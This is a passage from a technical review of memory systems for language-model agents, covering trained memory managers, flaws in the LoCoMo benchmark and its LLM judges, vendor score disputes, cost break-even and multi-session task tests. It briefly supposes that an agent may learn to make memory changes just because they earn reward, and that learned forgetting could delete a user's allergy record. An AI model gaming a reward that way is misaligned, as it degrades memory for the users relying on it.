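Using MEM1's prompt and removing old text in the same way helped an untrained model only a little, so most of the gain came from training. On the 16-question tasks, MEM1's longest prompts averaged about 1,040 tokens, against 3,840 for the 14B model. MEM1's main result is that it scored 3.5 times as high as the 14B model, which is twice its size, but it averaged only 1.97 correct answers out of 16. Its accuracy per question fell from 35% with two questions to 12% with sixteen. The 14B model got fewer answers right with 16 questions than with eight, probably because of the task's format rather than a lack of space, since 3,840 tokens is a short prompt.

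Training on pairs of questions may also have taught MEM1 to handle lists of questions. Search-R1, which other researchers had trained on single questions, beat MEM1 on single questions by 44.5% to 40.5% but answered almost nothing correctly on the 16-question tasks. Testing a version of Search-R1 that was trained on pairs but kept its full history would have shown how much MEM1's compact state contributed.

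#### AgeMem and its six tools

*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgeMem, which gives one agent six tools. Three add, update and delete entries in a long-term store. The others retrieve entries, summarise part of the context window and remove irrelevant messages from it. The agent learns when to use each tool under a single reward.

Each training run has three stages. First, the agent reads facts in a casual conversation and can save some of them to a memory store. The program then clears the context window, keeps the store, and sends messages unrelated to the coming question. Finally, it asks a question that depends on the earlier facts. Those facts are no longer in the window, so the agent can answer only if it saved them and now retrieves them.

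The program runs each task eight times, compares the final rewards as in GRPO, and assigns each run's advantage to every step in it. A useless note in a successful run therefore gets as much credit as the note that supplied the answer. Over many runs, useful notes should appear more often in the successful ones, but the signal for any single note is weak.

One third of the reward depends on the answer, one third on how well the agent managed its context window, and one third on its long-term memory. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the untrained agent using Qwen2.5 7B scored 45.4. Training with the answer reward alone raised the score to 50.9, and training with the full reward raised it to 54.4.

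One part of the memory reward is crude because it rewards any update or deletion, whether or not the change was an improvement. After training, the Qwen2.5 agent made 0.13 updates and 0.08 deletions per task, up from almost none. The increase may reflect better upkeep, or the agent may just have learned that changes earned a reward.

The averages below cover HotpotQA and four other sets of tasks: household chores described in text, simulated science experiments, planning puzzles and navigation on a grid.

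| System | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| Mem0 | 37.1 | 44.7 |
| A-Mem | 36.8 | 45.7 |
| AgeMem's tools, untrained | 33.4 | 45.6 |
| AgeMem, trained | 42.0 | 54.3 |

Without training, the Qwen2.5 agent did worse with AgeMem's tools than with no memory on the planning puzzles and the navigation tasks. When Yu and colleagues gave Mem0, A-Mem and a third system, LangMem, the same context tools and training, their averages on three of the task sets rose to between 40.7 and 41.7, compared with 43.7 for AgeMem. The training and context tools therefore mattered more than the choice of memory system.

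The choice of tools may also affect how much a model can learn. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that keeps its memory in ordinary files. The agent succeeded on 54.4% of tasks, compared with 48.0% for the best alternative. AgeMem's success rate was far lower. One proposed explanation is that file commands appear throughout a model's earlier training, while AgeMem's special tools are new to it. This fits Letta's argument for storing memories as files.

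### Giving credit before the end

Yue, Peng and colleagues (2026) address the credit problem in *Mem-T*. They point out that an agent may carry out hundreds of memory operations before a question produces a single reward of 0 or 1. Their agent keeps facts, lessons from experience, raw messages and a running summary, and can search for up to six steps before answering.

To train its searches, the program builds trees. It lets the agent work through a question once, returns to several points along the way, and has it continue differently from each. The value of a step is the average score of the attempts that branch from it. If the agent first searches for "Andrew's dogs" and the two continuations score 1.0 and 0.6, that search has a value of 0.8. If a search for "Andrew's hobbies" leads to scores of 0.2 and 0, it has a value of 0.1. The reward also includes the share of the needed evidence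 that each step retrieved:

reward of a step = α × share of evidence found + average final score

The agent writes to memory long before it sees a question, so Yue and colleagues assign credit to each write afterwards, based on later attempts at the question. A write gets credit if it came from a turn containing evidence for the question, and a tenth as much if the agent only retrieved the resulting entry. They then rank the writes, keep the better half of each kind and train the model to imitate those.

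On LoCoMo, with Qwen3 4B, the results were:

| Version of Mem-T | F1 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.4 |
| Trained with ordinary GRPO | 53.6 |
| Trained with trees and later credit | 58.7 |
| The same, without training for writing | 55.4 |
| The same, without training for searching | 53.4 |

Ordinary GRPO added four points, and the more detailed rewards added another five. On multi-hop questions, GRPO made no difference, while the full method raised F1 from 38.4 to 45.1. These results are good evidence that intermediate rewards help, though some of the benefit probably comes from LoCoMo's labels, which mark the turns that contain each answer. The method uses these labels to reward both searches and writes. A real assistant's conversations have no such labels, so the method would have to rely on whether the agent retrieved an entry, which is a weaker signal.

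#### Writing advice from experience

*Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles both storage and credit differently. When an agent starts a task, a memory model based on Qwen2.5 7B either writes brief advice from what it learned in training or writes nothing, instead of retrieving entries. The agent, which is separate from the memory model, then does the task.

Training has two stages. The memory model first learns to reproduce hints that another program extracted from past attempts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning teaches it which advice helps and when to stay out of the way. For each task, the program runs the agent once without advice and several times with different advice:

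Δ = reward without advice − average reward with advice

If the agent succeeds without advice but only half the time with it, Δ is 0.5, and training makes the model more likely to write nothing. Training also slightly penalizes long advice. Comparing the same task with and without memory measures whether memory helped, which a reward based only on success does not. After training, the model withheld advice on about 71% of the easiest web tasks and 13% of the hardest.

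With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, Mem-π raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of website tasks, from 27.1% to 43.1%. The first stage, imitation, reached 35.0% on its own, about half the gain. Across four sets of tasks, Mem-π averaged 55.4%, compared with 45.3% for the agent alone and 49.2% with Memory-R1.

Mem-π can adapt its advice to a new task, while a stored entry stays fixed. In one case, the closest past task concerned the first two rows of a table and the new one concerned the first three. The retrieved hint still referred to two rows, while Mem-π changed the number to three. But nobody can trace the advice back to the experience behind it, and deleting a single experience would probably mean retraining the model. This makes the method a poor fit for personal facts that a user may want to correct or erase.

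### Better memory decisions or familiar questions?

Several of these tests closely resemble the training data. Memory-R1 and Mem-T were tested on LoCoMo conversations that they hadn't been trained on, but the style of question and answer was the same. In one of Mem-π's tests, on business software, the training and test tasks used the same 33 templates with different details. Training on templates is useful to a company that repeats the same procedures, but a good score on those templates isn't evidence of general judgement about what to remember.

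AgeMem provides the best evidence of a broader skill, because Yu and colleagues trained it only on HotpotQA. Below, I compare the trained and untrained agents' average results on the four other sets of tasks.

| Gain from training, in points | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| The four unfamiliar sets | 8.4 | 10.7 |

Familiarity with the questions can't explain gains this large on unfamiliar tasks, but the skill that carried over may not have been managing memory. Training also gave the agent practice in calling tools correctly and persisting through a long task, which would help it navigate a grid even if its notes were no better. The Qwen3 result suggests this, since the agent gained 15 points on navigation and only one on the questions it had trained on.

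Other transfers were less successful. Yan and colleagues tested Memory-R1 on LongMemEval without further training, using a version whose histories contain only the relevant sessions. GRPO raised the judge score from 44.2 to 55.4 with Llama and from 53.2 to 57.8 with Qwen, but PPO lowered Qwen's to 47.4. When Yue and colleagues ran MEM1 on LongMemEval's longer histories, it answered only 19.0% of questions correctly, compared with 56.6% for ordinary retrieval with a smaller model. MEM1 had learned to keep the information needed for a question it already had, but in a conversation the question comes later. Mem-T scored 65.8% on the same test, but the comparison did not include an untrained Mem-T, so much of the score may be due to its design rather than its training.

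A more direct test keeps the same memories and changes the model that reads them. *MemRSI* (2026) did this with a trained memory manager. Every answering model scored between 3.8 and 6.3 points higher with the manager's learned store than with a comparison store, so the improvement came from the memories, not one model's style of answering. Mem-π's advice also helped GPT-5.4 mini, although Mem-π was trained with a different agent. These results, along with Mem-T's three-point loss when its writing was left untrained, show that training can improve what a system writes, though the gains are smaller than the headline comparisons with Mem0 and A-Mem suggest.

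Learning what to discard is riskier. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trained a rule for choosing which memories to keep. On 50 new tasks similar to those in training, agents with any kind of memory solved 47 to 49, and agents without memory solved 39. The learned rule did as well as keeping everything, with half the storage. But Du warns that learned forgetting could delete safety-critical information. If none of the training questions depends on an allergy, the manager loses no reward for deleting the record of Maya's allergy, and under AgeMem's reward it could even gain some.

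## What tests of conversational recall show

The main results for A-Mem, MemInsight and Memory-R1 all come from LoCoMo. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the reference answers are, how strict the judge is and how many questions each score covers.

### Errors in LoCoMo and its marking

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists wrong reference answers for 99 (6.4%) of the 1,540 questions that most papers use. In one case the expected answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only says "this beauty", and the caption of the shared picture mentions a red sports car. The car's name appears only in the search terms that annotators used to find the picture, and no memory system receives those terms. In another case, someone speaking on a Thursday refers to "last Saturday", but the answer key gives the Sunday. Twenty-four questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

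A perfect system would therefore score only about 93.6%. If the errors affected every system equally, they would shrink the gaps slightly without changing the order. Two systems with true scores of 80% and 75% would score about 74.9% and 70.2%. But a system that mixes up speakers may match the answer key where the key makes the same mistake. A system that matched 30 more of the 99 wrong answers than another would gain 1.9 points on it from those errors.

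Chance adds more uncertainty. A score of 70% on 1,540 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. For scores near 50% on a single question type, the margin is about 3 points for single-hop questions, 5 or 6 for temporal and multi-hop questions, and 10 for the 96 open-domain questions. Comparing two systems on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat, because they tend to fail on many of the same ones. But all the questions come from just ten conversations, so a system that handles one conversation badly can lose many points. A lead of one or two points on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence that one system remembers better than another.

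The LLM judge is a bigger problem. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions, keeping to the right topic, and had GPT-4o mini mark them with the instructions used in published tests. The judge accepted 62.81%. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but passed nearly two thirds of the vague answers. Suppose that two systems each answer 60% of questions correctly, but one makes specific mistakes and the other gives vague answers when it doesn't know:

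specific mistakes: 60 + 40 × 0.11 = 64.4%

vague answers: 60 + 40 × 0.63 = 85.2%

The judge would score the vague system 21 points higher. Real systems make both kinds of mistake, so the distortion is probably much smaller. Penfield Labs go too far in concluding that no score difference below 63 points can be interpreted, because that acceptance rate applies to answers written to test the judge's limits.

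The judge's instructions matter too. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini mark five systems' LoCoMo answers using instructions from three different projects, and also calculated F1.

| System | F1 | Judge, MAGMA's instructions | Judge, Nemori's instructions | Judge, SimpleMem's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 46.7 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| Nemori | 50.2 | 60.2 | 78.1 | 64.9 |
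| MemoryOS | 41.3 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| A-Mem | 11.6 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 48.2 |
| SimpleMem | 26.8 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 28.9 |

The judge ranked the lower three systems consistently, but MAGMA and Nemori each came first when the judge used its own project's instructions, and Nemori's score varied by 18 points. Jiang and colleagues, three of whom also created MAGMA, nevertheless conclude that the judge ranks systems consistently. A-Mem scored much lower than SimpleMem on F1 but about 20 points higher with the judge. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to A-Mem's paraphrasing, which F1 penalises.

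### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

In 2025 Mem0 and Zep, two companies that sell memory systems, disagreed publicly about their LoCoMo scores. Mem0 had tested its own product and several competitors, and reported about 68% for its best version and 65.99% for Zep. It claimed the best results of any memory system. Its paper also reports that its slowest responses came 91% sooner than when the model read the whole conversation.

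Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* blames Zep's low score on how Mem0 set up the test. Mem0 registered both speakers in each conversation as the user, so Zep's software probably treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Mem0 also added dates to the message text instead of using Zep's field for them, and ran searches one at a time when Zep can run them in parallel. In Zep's own run, the system scored 75.14%, about 7 points above Mem0. Zep had miscalculated its score in an earlier version of the article and later corrected it.

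Each company's product won when that company ran the test. Neither company has much reason to work hard at setting up a competitor's software well, and the outcome depends on details that readers can't learn from a published score. Letta made a similar complaint about the score that Mem0 published for MemGPT.

In Mem0's own paper, a model that read the whole conversation scored about 73%, 5 points above Mem0's best version. Zep's corrected score is 2 points higher than that model's, a difference of about 33 questions, but it comes from a different set-up. Zep gives a margin of 0.17 points, which apparently covers only variation between runs. The test has only 1,540 questions, which adds about 2 points of uncertainty in either direction. The dispute therefore provides no good evidence that either product recalls more than a model with the full text, though both may respond faster.

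### Longer histories and other kinds of memory

Zep argued that LoCoMo was too short and recommended LongMemEval, a 2024 test on which it had already published results. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 50 chat sessions between a user and an assistant. Each history contains about 115,000 tokens, roughly seven times as many as a LoCoMo conversation. The questions test whether a system can find a stated fact, combine information from several sessions, work out dates, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. Unlike LoCoMo, LongMemEval also tests whether a system uses the latest version of a fact that has changed.

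Penfield Labs consider LongMemEval a test of reading rather than memory, because its histories of 115,000 tokens fit in most current context windows. In results they cite from Mastra, GPT-4o scored 60.20% when it read the full history, which nearly filled its window, and 84.23% with Mastra's own memory system. The newer GPT-5 mini later scored 82.40% by reading alone, though with a different judge. Memory systems may have helped in 2025 partly because models read long texts badly. However, newer models don't always read better. GPT-6 Luna scored only 65.8% with the full history in Fu and colleagues' tests of SoMem.

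Jiang and colleagues propose checking each benchmark by subtracting the full-context score from the memory system's score:

Δ = score with memory − score with full context

They regard a benchmark as a meaningful test of memory only if Δ is well above zero. Δ is useful to report, but it depends on the system as well as the benchmark. A poor memory system can score below the full-context baseline even on a very good test. A longer version of LongMemEval avoids the problem because each history has about 1.5 million tokens, too many for a model with a million-token window to read in full.

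Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, which has 2,071 questions and histories of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. The program feeds the text to the agent in chunks and asks questions only at the end, so the agent has to decide what to keep without knowing what it will need. The test covers four abilities:

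- **Accurate retrieval** means finding a passage in documents, novels or chat histories. It includes a version of LongMemEval condensed into five dialogues of about 355,000 tokens, with 60 questions each.
- **Test-time learning** means picking up a task from examples in the history, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.
- **Long-range understanding** means summarising a novel or solving a detective story.
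- **Selective forgetting** means answering from the newer of two contradictory facts. The facts carry serial numbers, and the instructions say that higher numbers are newer.

These are the average scores with GPT-4o mini. In the first row, the model received only the most recent 128,000 tokens, so it missed the beginning of most histories.

| What the model worked from | Retrieval | Learning | Long-range | Forgetting | Overall |
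|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest 128,000 tokens | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Keyword search of the original text | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
| MemGPT | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 28.3 |
| Zep | 37.5 | 37.5 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 21.1 |

On the condensed version of LongMemEval, the model with the truncated history scored 30.7, MemGPT 32.0, Mem0 36.0 and Zep 38.3. Searching outside the window therefore helped a little when the history was too long to fit. But plain keyword search scored 45.3, and GPT-5 mini, whose window held the whole dialogue, scored 63.3.

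The comparison puts Mem0 and Zep at a disadvantage. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave them text in chunks of 4,096 tokens on every task, while MemGPT and keyword search received chunks of 512 on many of the retrieval tasks. Smaller chunks generally made retrieval more accurate. These systems were also not designed to summarise novels. Memory only partly explains the low forgetting scores. On questions that required combining several updated facts, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% with 6,000 tokens of facts but 14% with 32,000, even though it could read all of them.

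### Independent comparisons of A-Mem and MemGPT

The broadest comparison, *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* from June 2026, covers 11 datasets and 12 memory systems, including A-Mem and Letta's version of MemGPT. Two of its authors work at the company MemTensor and also co-wrote the paper on MemOS, one of the systems tested, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The table gives results for questions about time and changed facts. Answers had to match the reference answer exactly on LoCoMo, but only had to contain it on LongMemEval.

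| What the model worked from | LoCoMo, time | LongMemEval, changed facts | LongMemEval, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 8.1% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| Plain embedding search | 1.6% | 20.0% | 10.7% |
| Letta | 0.0% | 17.8% | 12.0% |
| A-Mem | 4.8% | 26.7% | 8.0% |
| Mem0 | 3.2% | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| Zep | 4.8% | 44.4% | 13.3% |
| Cognee | 4.0% | 37.8% | 18.7% |
| MemOS | 8.9% | 28.9% | 12.0% |

The LongMemEval results are probably based on 45 questions about changed facts and 75 about time, because all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of those totals. If so, A-Mem got three more questions about changed facts right than full context did, and Letta got one fewer, but these differences are too small to mean anything. Zep's lead of 11 questions is more convincing and fits its design, which marks old facts as out of date. Cognee, which like Zep stores facts in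 a graph, led on time with 14 correct answers out of 75.

Letta's word-overlap scores were much lower than these. On changed facts it scored 5.7, against 18.0 for full context, probably just because its replies were longer. They contained the right answer almost as often. A-Mem's first ten results contained the relevant part of the conversation for 85.9% of LoCoMo questions, but as with MemInsight, good retrieval didn't guarantee good answers.

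#### No design leads everywhere

No system came first on every test. Zep had the highest accuracy on LongMemEval, at 48.0% as scored by an LLM judge, while MemOS had the highest exact-match rate on LoCoMo, at 11.5%. The researchers conclude that a system does well when its structure suits the questions. Records of how facts relate and change help with information scattered across sessions. Finding a detail in one long conversation works better when the system first locates the right part and then searches within it.

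Wu and colleagues reached a similar result in April 2026. With Qwen2.5 7B, A-Mem had an F1 score of 26.7 on LoCoMo and MemGPT 19.4, but on LongMemEval MemGPT led by 29.2 to 25.5. They shortened every answer before scoring it, so wordy replies didn't count against MemGPT. Among the existing systems, MemOS scored highest on LoCoMo, and MemTree, which arranges memories in a tree, scored highest on LongMemEval. A new system that Wu and colleagues built from parts of the others beat them all on both tests. Their main comparison includes neither full context nor plain search, so it doesn't show whether any of the memory systems improves on those simpler methods.

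#### What summarising loses

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* also reports that each step of abstraction loses information. The clearest evidence is a test of three versions of LightMem, a fairly simple memory system. The researchers stored the user's messages in full, removed filler words from them, or replaced them with summaries:

| What the system stored | LoCoMo, F1 | LongMemEval, answers containing the reference |
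|---|---|---|
| The user's messages in full | 38.9 | 26.0% |
| The same messages without filler | 38.6 | 10.7% |
| Summaries of each session | 15.6 | 11.7% |

Removing filler did not reduce the number of correct answers on LoCoMo but cut it by more than half on LongMemEval, perhaps because its questions more often require an exact name or title. Discarding text caused the drop, whereas adding more levels to MemTree, which organises text without removing it, raised its scores slightly.

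Wu and colleagues also conclude that a system should keep the original messages, partly because Mem0 often does better than its graph version, which stores only the relationships it extracts. With Qwen2.5 7B, though, Mem0 scored higher than the graph version on LongMemEval (32.5 to 30.7) but lower on LoCoMo (26.6 to 27.7), so the LightMem test is much stronger evidence.

#### Questions about time

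The June study concludes that raw long context outperforms most memory systems on questions that depend on time, because merging and summarising memories often removes the order of events. The LoCoMo results support this, since only MemOS matched more answers exactly than full context did. On LongMemEval, however, seven of the 11 memory systems beat full context when scored by word overlap. When scored by whether answers contained the reference, three beat it and three tied. The conclusion may hold only for short conversations. In a separate reading test, full context's score fell from 42.6% on short inputs to 19.0% on medium-length ones, while the score of SimpleMem, which stores condensed entries, barely changed.

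#### Building time and response time

A-Mem and Letta take far longer to build a memory store than most alternatives. In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured the whole process on one processor, using the condensed version of LongMemEval. None of the systems they tested was their own. The times below cover storing 1.8 million tokens of history and answering 300 questions with Qwen3 32B.

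| System | Correct answers | Total time | Calls to the language model and embedding model | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 300 | 4 kJ |
| A-Mem | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 19,230 | 116 kJ |
| Plain embedding search | 39.8% | 14 minutes | 610 | 4 kJ |
| Mem0 | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 4,538 | 51 kJ |
| Letta | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 18,394 | 186 kJ |

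Keyword search answered only about 13 more questions correctly than A-Mem, so their accuracy may well be the same, but A-Mem took 43 times as long. Letta spent about 13.3 of its 14.4 hours building its memory, which leaves roughly 13 seconds per question, compared with about 3 for keyword search.

Letta might do better with a stronger model. Omri and colleagues turned reasoning off, and they had to limit Letta's tool calls because the models they ran themselves sometimes made hundreds of identical calls. Keyword search can miss a memory that uses different words from the question, and Omri and colleagues found that its lead narrowed or disappeared on harder types of question.

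In Jiang and colleagues' February 2026 test, A-Mem took about 15 hours to build its memory of LoCoMo, longer than any other system tested. If that covers all ten conversations, it comes to about nine seconds per message. Once the notes were built, A-Mem answered in 1.18 seconds on average, including 0.06 seconds of searching, while the full-context method took 1.73 seconds.

The June study of 12 systems adds building time to answering time and divides the total by the number of questions. This gives 17.9 seconds per question for A-Mem, 35.9 for Mem0 and 155.1 for Zep, with no figure for Letta. A-Mem was faster than Mem0 in that study, but took nearly three times as long as Mem0 in the study by Omri and colleagues. Building times evidently depend a lot on the set-up, although both studies found that LLM-written memories took much more time than a plain index.

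Writing memories after each reply hides the delay only if the updates keep up with the user. When Omri and colleagues started a new session every five seconds, A-Mem, Letta and Mem0 fell behind and searched memories that were at least one session out of date. A-Mem's and Letta's token use also grew faster than the history, because they examined more of their stored memories with each new entry.

### Memory compared with reading everything

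In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) compared Mem0 with models that read the whole history. In their version of Mem0, the small model GPT-5 nano extracted the facts, and GPT-5 mini answered from the 20 that best matched the question. GPT-5 mini also judged all the answers by majority vote over three attempts. The third test in the table, PersonaMem v2, asks about users' habits and preferences.

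| What the model worked from | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | PersonaMem v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, with GPT-5 mini answering | 57.68% | 49.00% | 62.48% |
| The whole history, GPT-5 mini | 92.85% | 82.40% | 69.75% |
| The whole history, GPT-OSS-120B | 81.69% | 48.20% | 60.50% |

GPT-5 mini scored 33 to 35 points higher with the full history than with Mem0 on the first two tests, far more than errors in the answer key or chance could explain. Its full-history score on LoCoMo is also close to the 93.6% ceiling Penfield Labs calculated, although the two figures may not cover the same questions. If the full history is enough to score near the maximum, LoCoMo can no longer show that a memory system recalls more.

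Mem0's errors show which details it loses when it extracts memories from conversations. When asked how many days had passed between two museum visits, it answered zero, because it had stored the user's interest in art but not the dates of the visits. In another case, it had stored that a user managed interns at a startup but not that the user had worked as a marketing specialist. It also missed that a user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three. GPT-5 mini answered all three questions correctly when given the full conversation history.

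Mem0 came closer on PersonaMem v2, where short statements of fact are often enough. On LongMemEval, GPT-OSS-120B did no better with the whole history than Mem0 did, so full context helps only if the model can use it. The results cover only Mem0, tested before its April 2026 redesign and with a small model extracting the facts. They don't show that A-Mem or Letta would lose as much, since both keep the original messages.

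Reading everything takes longer, too. With GPT-4.1 mini, Omri and colleagues measured about 38 seconds per question for a history of 360,000 tokens.

#### The break-even calculation

Like A-Mem's notes, Mem0's facts cost money to extract and then save some on every question. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit assume that caching cuts the input price of each reading after the first to a tenth, and write the total costs after N questions as:

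memory: W + N × r

full context: F + (N − 1) × c

W is the cost of building the memory, r the cost of answering from it, F the cost of the first full reading and c the cost of each cached reading. For LongMemEval histories of about 100,000 tokens, their figures imply W = 4.37 cents, r = 0.132, F = 2.65 and c = 0.359. Memory becomes cheaper when:

N > (W − F + c) / (c − r) = (4.37 − 2.65 + 0.359) / (0.359 − 0.132) ≈ 9.2

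Memory therefore first becomes cheaper in total than full context at the tenth question. After 20 questions, memory has cost 7.0 cents and full context 9.5 cents, a saving of 26%.

As with A-Mem, longer histories hardly change the break-even point. It falls from 13 questions at 30,000 tokens to 9 at 200,000 and is still 9 at 500,000. For very long histories, the formula approaches 8.2, so at these prices memory needs at least nine questions to become cheaper.

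Caching matters much more, because without it memory is cheaper from the second question. Providers keep a cached prompt for a limited time, so someone who asks one question a day may pay the full price every time. The break-even point also depends on the prices of the two models. If extraction cost twice as much, it would move to the 29th question. If GPT-6 Astra answered the questions at $10 per million input tokens, reading the history once would cost about $1, and memory would be cheaper from the first question. The calculation also assumes that the history stays the same while the user asks about it, but an assistant in regular use has to keep extracting new facts.

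Finally, the comparison counts wrong answers the same as right ones. At the accuracies measured on LongMemEval, 20 questions would produce about 10 correct answers from Mem0 and 16 from full context. Memory would save 2.5 cents in total, but each correct answer would cost 0.71 cents, compared with 0.57 for full context. With caching, memory becomes cheaper per correct answer only after about 37 questions.

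## Does memory improve work on long tasks?

A question about the past usually shows what to look for. Asking which messaging platform a team uses implies that the platform is on record, while an instruction to send the team an update doesn't. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) therefore tests agents with instructions instead of questions. In one case, a chief executive named Morgan tells an agent in January, "still doing blue bottle if i'm out early enough". Later Morgan mentions being out early and asks for a small latte for pickup. The request doesn't name the café, so the agent has to suspect that an old conversation does.

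Mistakes also matter more when an agent acts. A user can ignore a wrong answer, but an agent using an outdated address may already have sent the parcel. Answer scores also don't always show which system completes more tasks. On DB-Bench, a set of database tasks in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, full context matched the reference output most often, but a memory system called MemoChat completed substantially more tasks.

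Long work can take two forms. An agent may spend hundreds of steps on one task, such as repairing software, until the record of its actions outgrows the context window. Or it may work in linked sessions, where the program running the agent clears the window after each session and later work depends on earlier results. Linked sessions require external memory even when the history is short. According to *Momento* (2026), many agent benchmarks never test work across linked sessions because each task stays within one session.

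### Carrying a fact into a later session

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a test in which agents use tools to change records in a simulated database. It covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In customer support, for example, a customer might agree on a partial refund in one session but tell the agent not to pay it yet, then ask for it in a later session without repeating the amount.

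A program decides whether the agent succeeded by checking the final state of the database, and the required change has to happen during the session being scored. Mishra and Mishra added this rule because some agents paid refunds too early and later sessions received credit for them. Another check ensures that the amount isn't in the later request or anywhere else the agent could look it up.

The main experiments cover 23,440 sessions and cost $42.57 to run. They compare an agent without memory to agents with five kinds of memory:

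- **Full replay** puts every earlier session in the prompt.
- **Embedding search** retrieves passages from earlier sessions.
- **A summary** covers all the sessions so far, and a model rewrites it after each one.
- **A fact store** holds extracted facts and overwrites a value when it changes.
- **A hybrid** combines the fact store with embedding search.

Mishra and Mishra built all five so that differences in product engineering wouldn't affect the comparison. MERIT therefore tests their own versions of these types of memory, not MemGPT, A-Mem or MemInsight. The program also places the memories in the prompt, so the test can't show whether an agent would search at the right time.

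Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that needed nothing from earlier sessions and none of those that did. With memory, it completed 55% to 100% of the tasks that relied on earlier sessions on the easy tier, where each task needs one fact. The test guarantees some of this gain, because an agent can't make a payment without knowing the amount, so the differences between kinds of memory are more informative.

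#### When the fact has changed

In the hard-tier tasks, the fact changes before the agent needs it, such as when a customer renegotiates the refund. The table gives the percentage of these tasks each model completed.

| Domain | Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Embedding search | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| | Summary | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| | Fact store | 100 | 100 | 93 |
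| IT operations | Embedding search | 95 | 45 | 38 |
| | Summary | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| | Fact store | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Personal assistance | Embedding search | 30 | 60 | 37 |
| | Summary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Fact store | 70 | 90 | 90 |

Full replay scored 100% with every model. Embedding search ranged from 30% to 95%, and repeating one of its tests with three random seeds gave 45%, 90% and 75%. Each run appears to include only about 20 dependent tasks, so individual scores are imprecise. Across the three domains, however, the summary beat embedding search by 28 to 44 points, depending on the model, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

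Embedding search retrieves the old and new values together, without dates, while the fact store and the summary keep only the new one. In the pilot, the hybrid did worse than the fact store alone in all three domains, because the search also retrieved the old values. A-Mem stores a date with every note, which might prevent some of these mistakes, but MERIT didn't test that.

The summary worked well in MERIT, but in StateMemBench, summaries written in advance led to more outdated answers. MERIT's histories last only four to six sessions, so there is much less for a summary to preserve.

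Implementation mattered as much as the type of memory. In the pilot, an early version of the summary that simply cut text off scored 0%, 15% and 0% in the three domains, while a version written by a model scored 100%, 70% and 100%. Replacing the fact store's hand-written extraction rules with a model lowered its score from 100% to 40% on IT tasks that needed several facts. Results for one type of memory therefore don't reliably predict how well a particular product will perform.

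#### Facts that the agent retrieves but doesn't use

In the pilot's hard tier, embedding search put the latest value in GPT-4.1 mini's prompt 55 times. The agent acted on it 30 times, or 55%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The true rate is probably a little higher, because Mishra and Mishra used a program that looked for the exact value in the agent's tool calls. A human reviewer of 100 cases found seven in which the agent had used the value in a form that the program missed.

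Sometimes the agent chose the old value or asked the user which one was right. When a task needed several facts, it often used only those closest to the wording of the request. Even with full replay, it left out at least one needed fact in half of these tasks in one domain. These searches would score as successes under recall@k.

#### The cost of each success

Mishra and Mishra compare the gain in success with the extra cost, including the cost of writing memories:

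extra successes per dollar = (success with memory − success without) / (cost with memory − cost without)

With GPT-4.1 mini on the easy tier, the fact store gave the best value in customer support (4,839) and personal assistance (3,245), and embedding search did in IT operations (6,629). The best method in each domain was 2.7 to 3.9 times as economical as full replay, which scored 1,222 to 1,741.

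However, even full replay cost less than a tenth of a cent per extra success. A business would lose far more from one wrong refund, so at these prices it should choose a method by reliability. Full replay used only about 2,900 tokens per session in customer support, but its cost disadvantage would grow with a longer history.

### Longer chains of sessions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 701 tasks that average about seven linked sessions each. Agents buy six compatible products, plan a trip as new travellers join, search the web under a growing list of conditions, or work through the steps of a proof or derivation from a research paper. *MemoryArena* tests MemGPT in its later form, Letta. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in full with GPT-5 mini.

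| What the agent worked from | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| Full context | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |

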